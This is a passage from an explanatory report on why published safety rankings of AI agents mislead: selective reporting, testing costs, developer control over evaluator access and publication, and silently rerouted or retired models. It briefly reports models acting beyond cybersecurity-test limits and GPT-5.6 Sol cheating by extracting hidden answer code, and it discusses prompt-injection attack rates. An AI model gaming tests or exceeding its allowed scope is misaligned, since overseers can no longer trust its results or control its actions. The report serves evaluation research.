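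Quietly retiring an old agent can make it look safer when a benchmark gets harder. Suppose attacks in an injection test succeed 20% of the time against one agent, Juniper, and 22% of the time against another, Larch. The operator then retires Juniper and adds an equal number of harder attacks, which succeed against Larch 40% of the time. Larch's published rate rises to 31%, while Juniper's stays at 20%. If the new attacks would have succeeded against Juniper 45% of the time, its rate on the full test would be 32.5%, and Larch would be the safer agent.

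Unequal sampling matters less, because most safety benchmarks give every model the same cases. Access to the test still matters, because a developer with the public cases can train a model to refuse those particular requests, and the model may still carry out similar ones.

### The best of ten equal variants

The gain from luck is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent behaves unsafely in 20% of cases in the long run, and a benchmark has 50 independent tasks. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one, is

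√(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 50) = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points.

Now suppose a developer tests ten variants, all with a true rate of 20%, and publishes the lowest result. If luck follows a bell curve, the lowest of ten independent results falls on average 1.54 standard errors below the true rate:

20 − 1.54 × 5.7 ≈ 11%.

The published rate is little more than half the true one, even though none of the variants is safer than the others. An exact calculation, which counts tasks in whole numbers, gives 11.7%. The table gives the bell-curve formula's results for other examples. The last column uses 629 test cases, the size of AgentDojo when it was introduced.

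| Variants tried | 50 cases | 200 cases | 629 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 16.8% | 18.4% | 19.1% |
| 5 | 13.4% | 16.7% | 18.1% |
| 10 | 11.3% | 15.6% | 17.5% |
| 27 | 8.7% | 14.3% | 16.8% |

Chance affects results less on larger tests, but the AgentDojo column probably understates its effect. The formula treats the 629 cases as independent, but they reuse 97 ordinary tasks. Similarity between variants, by contrast, reduces the effect of chance. If 27 related variants are equivalent to 5 to 19 independent ones, as in Yang and Chen's illustrations, the best result on 50 cases would be roughly 10% to 13%.

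LMArena points out that testing helps a developer find a better model. That is also true here, but it accounts for only a small part of the gain. Suppose the ten variants differ a little, with true rates typically within 3 points of 20%. If each is tested on 50 cases, the variant with the lowest result would show a rate of about 10% on average, but its true rate would be about 18%, so only about 2 points of the apparent 10-point improvement would be real.

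A ranker can ask each developer how many variants it tested on the benchmark and record the answer, or the lack of one, next to the score. A better check is to test the released model on new cases. Repeating the original 50 cases removes only some of the luck, because the developer may have chosen a variant that happens to do well on them.

### What developers report at release

Developers also choose which tests to mention when they release a model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) looked for results from seven prominent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, on nine capability benchmarks and nine safety and responsible AI benchmarks. Its tables show 36 of 63 possible capability results, but only five of 63 for safety and responsible AI. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with more than two of those five. The safety and responsible AI benchmarks did not include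 AgentHarm, AgentDojo or any other agent benchmark described earlier, so a ranker relying on the same kind of documents would probably find even less about agents.

Stanford HAI cautions that developers run safety tests internally but rarely publish results on benchmarks that others use. Gaps in a coverage table therefore include both tests that developers never ran and results that they withheld.

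Products sold as agents have similar gaps. The *2025 AI Agent Index* reviewed 30 widely used agents and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries (56%), compared with 17% of all 1,350 entries. Nine of the 30 agents had published capability benchmark results, while 25 had no published results from internal safety tests and 23 had no information about outside testing. The index rates 13 agents as having frontier levels of autonomy but found safety evaluations of agent behavior for only four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

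Developers may publish results that can't be compared directly. In early 2026, VentureBeat compared what three companies disclosed about prompt injection. Anthropic gave attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 in different settings, ranging from 0% to 78.6%, and showed how they changed over up to 200 attempts. OpenAI gave only benchmark scores for GPT-5.2. Google described Gemini 3's improvement over earlier models without giving absolute rates.

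Someone who copies these figures into a ranking could easily penalize the company that disclosed the most, because Anthropic's row would contain a 78.6% and Google's would be blank. OpenAI has since published more. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the model's system card, OpenAI's safety document for it, shows few failures when attacks arrive directly in chat and more when they arrive through tools and outside content. An agent ranking needs the results for tools and outside content, and a company that published only its chat results would look safer than it should.

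Interviews with developers offer one explanation for the gaps. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 release reports and 248 later sources for evidence on topics such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. Developers reported little themselves, and less over time on bias and environmental impact. The developers interviewed said they give such disclosures low priority unless they help sell the product or satisfy a legal requirement. The study doesn't cover agent safety, but developers have the same reasons to leave out an injection test.

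Outside evaluators fill some of the gaps. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 102,000 published results and found that 98.2% of model–benchmark pairs had results from only one party. The developer was the only source for 15.1% of pairs on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The low safety figure is partly good news, because independent testing is more common there, but it would also be low if developers published few safety results. An agent safety benchmark could be classed as either an agent or a safety benchmark, so a ranker should count the sources for each column.

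A second source is valuable because scores from different organizations often differ. In 94 of the 181 cases where the researchers could compare such scores (52%), the difference exceeded their 5% threshold. They don't report whether developers' scores were usually more favorable, and some of the differences may come from chance or from different settings. The settings are hard to check because few are recorded. For 180 pairs with both a developer's result and an outside one, developers had recorded none of the basic details needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature setting, which controls how much a model's answers vary. Outside evaluators had recorded 16.6% of them.

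### Which models and scores an evaluator picks

Evaluators have more reason than developers to be neutral, but their choices also shape a ranking. An older LMArena policy, *Chatbot Arena Policy*, described the operators' decisions about which models to add as "rather ad-hoc" and guided by the community's perceived interest. A safety ranking built that way would cover famous models first and could leave out a little-known agent however badly it behaved. If evaluators write down the rule for including models before seeing any scores, it is harder to drop a model because its result is awkward. The rule might be to include every model above a certain number of users on a fixed date.

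Anyone compiling published scores also has to decide which one to use when two sources disagree. Zeng and Papailiopoulos prefer the developer's release blog, followed by the system card, the technical report, the model's download page and, last, the benchmark's own leaderboard. That order may do little harm when the aim is to predict missing scores, but a safety ranking that followed it would use the developer's own result instead of an independent one whenever both exist. If a developer reports 12% and an outside evaluator finds 20% on the same version of the test, the ranker should record both and rank the model on the outside result, unless there is a specific reason to doubt it.

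### Trying to correct for selective reporting

*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* applies the Heckman selection model, a correction from economics, to benchmark tables in an attempt to estimate how much selective reporting has distorted a table and subtract that amount.

The model has two equations. One predicts whether a result gets reported, and the other predicts the score:

a result is reported if a + u > 0

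score = predicted score + e

Here *a* is the part of the reporting decision that we can predict from observable facts, such as the model's other scores. The terms *u* and *e* stand for everything we can't observe. The method assumes that *u* and *e* follow a joint bell curve with a correlation ρ. If developers tend to report an unsafe rate when it is lower than expected, ρ is negative. Averaged over the reported results,

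score = predicted score + ρ × σ × λ(a),

where σ is the typical size of *e*, and λ(a) is a known function that grows as reporting becomes less likely.

Suppose σ is 10 points and ρ is −0.5. If a result had a 30% chance of being reported, λ is 1.16, so the reported rates are on average 5.8 points too low. If the chance was 90%, λ is 0.19 and they are on average only 1 point too low. Under this model, published scores are least trustworthy on benchmarks that few developers report.

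ρ is hard to estimate because the missing scores can't be seen. An instrument, a factor that affects whether a score is reported but not the score itself, makes the estimate possible. Without one, the same facts predict both reporting and scores, and the estimate depends entirely on the assumption that the hidden factors follow a bell curve.

The paper tests this on simulated data with a true ρ of 0.9. With an instrument, intervals meant to contain the truth 90% of the time did so 88.9% of the time, even in regions where few results were reported. Without one, they did so only 40.3% of the time. A second way of fitting the model gave wider intervals that contained the truth 84.7% of the time, but it estimated ρ at 0.14 and its predictions were still badly off. An analyst with real data wouldn't know the true ρ and might be reassured by those intervals.

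For the benchmark tables, the paper used the eight most-reported datasets for each type of task in Papers with Code, a public archive. It predicted both reporting and scores from the same information, the dataset and the model's results elsewhere, so it had no instrument. As a result, 8 of the 13 fits failed, with ρ at its limit of 1 or −1. Taken literally, such a value would mean that the hidden reasons for reporting a score completely determine how far the score departs from its prediction, which is hard to believe.

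The other fits disagreed about the sign of ρ, so a ranker can't tell from them whether to adjust reported unsafe rates up or down. In the example with a 30% chance of reporting, those rates would be about 10 points too low if ρ were −0.9 and about 10 points too high if it were 0.9. A ranker who corrected a table with either number would mostly be adding an assumption.

Lin and Lin instead took the pattern of gaps in developers' reported scores and imposed it on a much fuller table of results from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. They then estimated each model's general ability from the remaining scores and used it to predict scores they had set aside. With the gaps imposed, the average rank correlation between the ability estimates and the set-aside scores fell from an already weak 0.23 to 0.08. The experiment can't show whether developers leave out their worst results, because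 it copied only the pattern of gaps and not the missing scores themselves. Lin and Lin say that this bias remains unidentified.

A ranker with some money for testing can create an instrument by drawing lots to decide which models to test. The draw affects which results exist but not how the models behave. Suppose 20 models have no published injection result and the ranker can afford to test five. If those five average a 35% attack success rate on the same test where the models with published results average 20%, the ranker has a direct estimate of how much safer the published results make the whole group look. Five models give only a rough estimate, but it doesn't depend on assuming a bell curve or on any explanation of why the results were missing.

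## Paying for tests and getting permission to run them

Testing even five extra models costs money, and for most leading models it also requires the cooperation of the company that serves them. A small budget leaves a ranking without results for the most expensive models, and a refusal can exclude any model that its developer or a government would rather not have outsiders test.

### What a round of agent tests costs

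Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on HAL's 21,730 attempts at individual tasks, which covered nine models and nine benchmarks. The average was about $1.84 per attempt, or $490 per model–benchmark pair. These figures cover only computing. Before HAL's software existed, setting up a single benchmark could take someone a week.

Few cells cost close to the average. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists the cheapest and most expensive full runs for seven of the benchmarks, as shown on HAL's leaderboard in April 2026.

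| Benchmark | Cheapest pass | Most expensive pass |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | $0.19 | $77 |
| TAU-bench Airline | $0.31 | $180 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | $2 | $510 |
| SciCode | $0.12 | $625 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | $4 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | $5 | $1,610 |
| GAIA | $7.80 | $2,829 |
| **All seven** | **about $19** | **about $7,430** |

Much of the spread comes from token prices. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, compared with $0.10 and $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The scaffold also affects the cost. A separate $22,000 study called Exgentic found a 33-fold difference in cost between agent setups on identical tasks.

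Repeating each test multiplies the cost. Hugging Face's article estimates that a statistically credible version of HAL would need eight passes per cell and cost about $320,000. The table below applies the same multiplier to the costs of an evaluator who adds one new frontier model every month.

| What the evaluator tests | One pass | Eight passes |
|---|---|---|
| One model at HAL's average cost, nine benchmarks | $4,400 | $36,000 |
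| Twelve such models in a year | $53,000 | $427,000 |
| One model at the highest April 2026 costs, seven benchmarks | $7,400 | $59,000 |
| Twelve such models in a year | $89,000 | $713,000 |

The last two rows are probably more accurate for frontier models, but they are rough estimates. They add up the cost of the most expensive setup on each benchmark, and those setups may use different models. The leaderboard's leading entries also date from 2025.

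Extra passes over the same test cases are worth paying for only if the agent behaves differently from one attempt to the next. Consider an agent with an unsafe rate of 20% on 50 cases. If every attempt has an independent 20% chance of being unsafe, running eight passes instead of one cuts the standard error from 5.7 percentage points to 2. If the agent always fails the same ten cases, every pass gives the same result, and the money is better spent on new cases.

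Repeating a test also shows how a small risk adds up. An agent that does something unsafe in 5% of its attempts at a task has a 34% chance of doing it at least once in eight attempts. On the capability benchmark τ-bench, which includes TAU-bench Airline, performance can instead drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed on all eight runs.

Methods for making tests cheaper work poorly for agents. Researchers have cut the computing needed for some chat-style tests by a factor of 100 to 200 while ranking models in nearly the same order. For agents, the largest reduction that Hugging Face's article reports is a factor of 2 to 3.5, from keeping only tasks with past pass rates between 30% and 70%. That filter is a poor fit for a safety ranking because it could drop an attack that works on only 5% of agents, which may be the one a buyer most needs to know about.

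Grading can cost more than running the agent. On PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce 20 research papers, the runs cost about $8,000. Using OpenAI's small o3-mini model as the judge adds $1,320, while using the larger o1 would add about $16,600. Evaluators also have to choose between cheaper and more expensive judges for ODCV-Bench's panel.

Some safety tests are far cheaper than any of this. At the 2024 prices given earlier, eight passes through AgentHarm's public tasks for twelve models would cost less than $400, so cost explains few of the missing AgentHarm results. Cost is more likely to explain missing results for tests with long tasks, isolated computers or several judges.

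### Which models a small budget removes

Suppose an evaluator has $5,000 to compare ten models on a test priced like GAIA. Eight of the models cost $100 each to test and two flagships cost $2,800 each, for a total of $6,400. Dropping one flagship cuts the total to $3,600 and leaves nine models in the table. Dropping all eight cheap models cuts it only to $5,600, which is still over budget. Almost any evaluator in this position will drop a flagship, as HAL's team did when they skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web.

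The flagship model's missing result may make it look safer than it is. More capable models tended to be easier to attack on AgentDojo, so that result could well be worse than the average for the remaining models.

A cheaper scaffold might make it possible to fill in a score that would otherwise be missing because of the test's cost. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with one scaffold cost $1,577 and completed 40% of tasks, while GPT-5 with another cost $171 and completed 42%. But a safety score from a different scaffold may not be comparable with the other scores on the same test, as GPT-4's two results on InjecAgent showed.

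An evaluator also has to choose between testing more models and testing the same ones more often. The $320,000 that buys eight passes for each of nine models would buy one pass for each of 72. HAL's team chose reliability and paused adding new models because it thought the headline numbers were still too noisy. That is sensible for a research project, but HAL now lacks the newest models, which buyers are most likely to ask about.

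Sharing results would let evaluators test more with the same money. One independent team spent about $46,000 on 242 agent runs to reproduce HAL's work. If evaluators published every attempt in a common format, as Hugging Face's article recommends, the next team could spend its money on getting results that are missing from the rankings.

### What an evaluator needs from the developer

Most evaluators reach commercial models through an API, which lets software send requests to a model. The company that runs the API controls much of what evaluators can test.

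| What the evaluator needs | Who grants it | Cells likely to stay empty without it |
|---|---|---|
| Free API credits | Usually the developer | Expensive models on long tests |
| A high enough rate limit | The company serving the model | Long tests and repeated runs |
| Approval after an identity check | The company serving the model | New models, for volunteers or for researchers in countries the company doesn't serve |
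| Terms of service that allow the test | The developer or host | Tests built from harmful requests or attacks |
| A place among selected users | The developer, sometimes after a government's request | Every test of a restricted or internal model |
| A version with safeguards switched off | The developer | Tests of what the model would do if its safeguards failed |

Credits from developers change which models are missing from a ranking. An evaluator who has to pay for every test drops the most expensive models, but one who receives credits can test any model whose developer chose to help, so the remaining gaps depend on developers' decisions. If companies with safer models are more willing to give credits, results that would have been missing because of price are instead missing not at random, meaning that whether a model is tested depends partly on how safe it is.

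Rate limits mainly slow testing down. If each of AgentDojo's original 629 cases took 20 calls of 5,000 tokens, the full test would use about 63 million tokens. That would take a little over five hours at 200,000 tokens a minute and more than four days at 10,000. An evaluator with a deadline may abandon the test, as happened with Llama 4 Maverick in the 12-model comparison.

Terms of service pose a particular problem for safety testing because an automated abuse filter can't necessarily distinguish a researcher running AgentHarm from a criminal. If the provider suspends the account during the test, the evaluator has an incomplete result and may also lose access to the provider's other models.

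Only the developer of a closed model can supply a version with the safeguards off, and it has good reason to be careful. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents at two outside testing partners in which models had acted beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests. Some tests of this kind deliberately lower the safeguards to measure what a model can do. OpenAI saw the incidents as a reason to work more closely with evaluators, but they are also a reason for strict rules about who receives such versions.

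Results from these versions don't belong in the same column as results from public versions. If an agent would carry out 40% of harmful requests without safeguards, and its safeguards block 70% of those, the public product has an unsafe rate of 12%. A ranking that lists this agent at 40% and a rival tested through its public API at 15% would place the safer product lower, only because its developer gave testers more access.

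### How evaluators pay their way

METR, a nonprofit that tests whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents, runs on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. But it says it uses "significant free tokens", and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners that have provided access and tokens. If a company stopped providing them, METR could have to pay a large bill or run fewer tests of that company's models.

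The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has government backing, so it doesn't rely on the companies for income. It also helps fund METR, so a ranker shouldn't treat agreement between the two as fully independent.

In other arrangements, the developer pays the evaluator directly. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator paid this way knows that the developer will decide whether to hire it again, though that doesn't make its results wrong.

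### Britain's AISI and the September models

Government backing did not guarantee AISI access to new models. On September 22, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Politico's sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official defended the request, saying that the companies are American and that the same policy applies to every new frontier model.

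Neither company had confirmed the account to Kelly by publication. Kelly also said it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI, which has typically tested models before release.

By December, AISI was testing some of OpenAI's strongest models. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that both models had taken over a simulated company network in every completed run. It ran them with their safeguards off, so OpenAI was clearly still cooperating. But these weren't the models in the September reports, so we can't tell from this result whether AISI ever received Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, or how long any delay lasted.

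If the policy does cover every American frontier model, a delay of this kind leaves a gap in a ranker's data that is unrelated to how safe the model is. The gap still affects the order, because a ranking published during the delay would rate Chinese and European models partly on AISI's tests but have no such results for the newest American models.

### The dispute over who controls publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

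The companies' main worry was that evaluators working inside their offices could take trade secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having staff watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A third person told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information about a model's risks. If that is right, a company acting in good faith could still remove the evidence that readers most need.

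*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) cites sources who said that the companies wanted strict control until at least October 5. One said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by October 8. Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic replied that its established evaluators choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that firms new to its models must for now submit their reports for approval. OpenAI denied wanting to sign off entire reports. It usually cuts confidential details and lets evaluators disclose any large redactions.

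Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would receive "employee-like access". Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show this material to evaluators and let them publish their conclusions.

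The first results came in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether they mattered to its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

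*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had objected to this kind of arrangement in September. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. The essay argues that safety standards can't develop if the public has to rely on opaque judgments, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might undermine human control. The same objection applies to a ranking, because a verdict that a model's risk is "low" can't go into a table of unsafe rates, and nobody can convert it into a rate without the evidence.

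### What OpenAI's embedded evaluators may do

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, tried to set common terms before most of these deals existed. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 18, 2026), has more than 100 signatories. Some work at METR or at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, so they had an interest in wider access for evaluators.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Transluce, METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in enough detail to compare them with the letter.

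| The letter's condition | Transluce's terms with OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent, keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings | Transluce takes no payment and controls its report. OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the embedded staff |
| Companies use several evaluators with different expertise | OpenAI chose four organizations |
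| Evaluators can publish findings and evidence, apart from limited redactions, and can speak freely to the company's board | OpenAI can request redactions of any non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models. A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation gets the full findings |
| Companies don't retaliate, and funding survives unflattering findings | Transluce lists no such protection, but it can take disputes to the same committee |
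| Evaluators get the access that highly privileged employees have | Transluce gets a handful of models and selected internal tests for six weeks. It says this is not comparable to employee-level access |

Transluce will also report what access it asked for and what OpenAI declined. This helps people who compile rankings: where a result is missing because OpenAI refused access, they can say so instead of leaving the gap unexplained.

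Apollo Research, which studies whether models could covertly work against their developers, has somewhat different terms. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

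Critics compare these terms with a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomes the pilots and thinks they plausibly meet OpenAI's commitments under a separate White House accord, but concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many AI safety researchers agreed. OpenAI describes the pilots as a first phase, and Transluce expects a follow-up with broader access in early 2027, though the details are not final.

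Even if these pilots succeed, they will fill few of the empty cells in a ranking table. METR's alignment assessment concentrates on one large training run, and Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce may run some of its own evaluations on released models, and these seem the most likely to produce results that a ranker could compare across companies. The ranker would still need results from the same tests on other developers' models.

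### Which way access biases a ranking

Cooperative developers can look worse in a ranking because outsiders examine their models more closely, but they can also look better because they can block bad results. The size of each effect depends on what goes into the ranking.

If a ranking counts failures, testing an agent more makes it look worse. Suppose two agents both behave unsafely in 2% of cases. An evaluator who runs 1,000 cases on the first and 100 on the second will find about 20 failures in the first and about two in the second. If the ranking uses failure rates instead, the two agents tie on average, and the extra cases only make the first agent's result more precise.

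Rates can still mislead when some testers have more attempts per case than others. If each attempt at an injection attack has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% with ten attempts and 87% with 200. A developer that funds a long attack campaign will therefore report a far higher attack success rate for the same agent than one that allows only a short test.

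A company's power to block results has the opposite effect, making its models look safer than they are. Suppose the unsafe rates of a company's models follow a bell curve with an average of 20% and a standard deviation of 10 points. If the company blocks every result above 25%, about 31% of the results disappear, and the average of the rest falls to about 15%.

The next table combines the two effects for four invented agents that behave identically. Each has an unsafe rate of 20% on a standard test and 35% on a deeper test that requires special access or the model's weights.

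| The agent's developer | Standard test | Deeper test | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the model's weights | 20% | 35% | 27.5% |
| Grants access and allows publication | 20% | 35% | 27.5% |
| Grants access and blocks the result | 20% | empty | 20% |
| Refuses access | 20% | empty | 20% |

The two less open developers appear 7.5 points safer. A ranker can remove this advantage by basing the ranking only on the standard test and reporting the deeper results separately. If anyone can run a test through a public API, the developer usually has no contractual right to block the result, but it can still restrict the tester's account.

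Developers have the most difficulty preventing tests of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. They can't withdraw the files from people who already have them, and testers can remove safeguards themselves. In principle, these models should have the fewest missing results, but very large ones need expensive hardware, and an evaluator's own institution may forbid their use, as happened with DeepSeek in ODCV-Bench. When tested, open-weight models are likely to have more bad results on record than equally unsafe closed ones.

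For METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the model's raw written reasoning and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report, and METR noted that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. The review led to no changes in METR's conclusions or tone, and METR considers it reasonable for companies to check reports for trade secrets. But it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The case shows that a company with a veto may let an unflattering result through, but not how often this happens, because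 a report that a company blocked entirely might leave no public trace.

METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had monitored its own use of the model, found incidents of misconduct and shared them, because this suggests that OpenAI might catch worse behavior too. A ranking that simply counted known incidents would give OpenAI a worse score than a company that never looked for them.

The same problem affects comparisons between companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk from AI agents used inside those companies. A ranking that deducted points based on the report's findings would deduct none from developers outside the pilot.

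Rankings that mix ordinary tests with tests that require special access from the company probably favor companies that refuse that access. Where evaluators need a company's approval to publish, the advantage may shift to companies that cooperate and then veto publication. Neither effect should be large when all agents are given the same test through public APIs.

### Scoring a company that does not answer

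Rankings of companies must also choose how to treat a developer that ignores a question. In a July 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that publishes the AI Safety Index, asked developers whether they had commissioned outside testing before release. OpenAI said it had, and named the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It said testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates.

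How a survey like this treats missing answers can decide the ranking. Suppose one company answers all ten questions and has good practices on six. Another has good practices on five and answers only those. Leaving out the blanks gives the companies 60% and 100%, while counting a blank as "no" gives them 60% and 50%. Counting blanks as "no" gets the order right here, and it is easier to defend in general, because the company knows the answers and chose not to give them.

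If a ranking of agents copied that rule and counted every empty cell as a 100% unsafe rate, little-known models would come last even if nobody had tried to test them. The rule is fairer when a developer has refused a specific request, or has a result and won't release it. To distinguish these cases from models nobody tried to test, the ranker has to send every developer the same request, with the same deadline, before looking at any scores.

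## Keeping results current when models change or disappear

A safety score is evidence about a model on the day of the test. The company that serves it can later change the model's behavior without changing its name, or withdraw the model, which makes the test impossible to repeat.

In March 2026, Google shut down the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, one of the models in the ODCV-Bench results, and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Version 3.1 had a misalignment rate about 12 points lower, so an evaluator who repeated the benchmark in April under the old name would have mistaken the difference between the two models for an improvement in Gemini 3 Pro.

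### What can change under the same name

A snapshot is a version of a model that the provider says will not change, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer version at any time. Google moved the alias gemini-flash-latest to Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, so tests under that name in February and June measured different models.

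A snapshot fixes a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, but an agent's behavior also depends on the other parts in this table.

| What can change | Does a snapshot fix it? | What an evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, until the provider withdraws or reroutes the name | Use the snapshot's full name |
| System prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before the user's request | No | Write and save the prompt, where the provider allows it |
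| Safety filters, separate programs that block some requests or answers | No | Record the date and repeat the test |
| Host and numerical precision | No | Record the host and check what it serves |
| Scaffold | No | Save a copy of the code |
| Model used as judge | Only if the judge is a snapshot too | Save every transcript so that another judge can grade it |

A model's name doesn't always show whether the version is fixed. Anthropic's newer model names, such as claude-opus-5-5, have no date. Google says its "stable" names point to a specific model and that stable models "usually don't change". It gives gemini-3.5-flash as an example. But since October 8, 2026, requests for gemini-3.5-flash have gone to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

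Changes to system prompts and hosting faults have both caused problems. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, on the social network X. The same year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, even though that model had a dated snapshot.

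Products sold as complete agents can change their scaffold too. In September 2026, Google released a new version of its Antigravity Agent, which writes code and manages files. The new version added tools for searching files and code, and it edits specific lines instead of rewriting the whole file. Google scheduled the old version to shut down 18 days later, which left little time to test the two side by side.

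Evaluators may not even be able to reuse the same settings. Many set a model's temperature to zero to make its answers vary less. Google deprecated that setting in July 2026, and the version of Anthropic's API dated October 21 rejects it.

### How much notice each provider gives

The three largest American providers differ in how much notice they give before retiring a model and in how they handle requests to it afterward. The policies below come from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Google. The date Google rerouted Gemini 2.5 Pro requests comes from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's notices.

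| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google's Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialized variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews | 60 days for publicly released models | 2 weeks for previews and for changes to "latest" aliases, no stated minimum for stable models |
| Requests after the last day | Fail | Fail with an error message | Fail for some models, go to a newer model for others |
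| Recent example | GPT-5 and o3, ending December 11, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, retired November 30, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, rerouted December 1, 2026 |
| Notice in that example | 6 months | 61 days | 29 days |

Google's approach is the most dangerous for a ranking because it produces no error message. A script that tests gemini-2.5-pro still runs, but since December 1 its answers have come from Gemini 3.8 Flash. In September, Google had said that the 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would stay available until further notice. An error would be inconvenient, but it would keep evaluators from recording one model's behavior under another's name.

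OpenAI's schedule has exceptions. On October 14, 2026, it gave three months' notice that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 would end on January 14, 2027. Agent models are especially likely to be withdrawn soon after release because companies often release them as previews. The forum post *Deprecation notice* passed on OpenAI's warning that computer-use-preview, a model for operating a computer, would end in July 2026. OpenAI also withdrew an alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, in February 2026 with about three months' notice, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*.

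Anthropic also publishes the earliest date on which it might retire each current model. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, will stay available until at least September 22, 2027, a year after its release. A ranker can use these dates to decide which tests to run first.

When a developer retires a model, a missing result can become permanent. HAL's team skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because of the cost, and Anthropic retired the model on August 5, 2026. Anthropic says it is preserving its models' weights and hopes to make old models available again, but for now nobody can run the missing test through its API.

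The same model may stay available longer on another host. Amazon Bedrock and Google's hosting service for Claude set their own retirement dates. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer asked why one Google page listed no shutdown date for the model while another gave October 20, 2026. If a company tests a model on one service and its customers use another, the model's version and retirement date may both differ.

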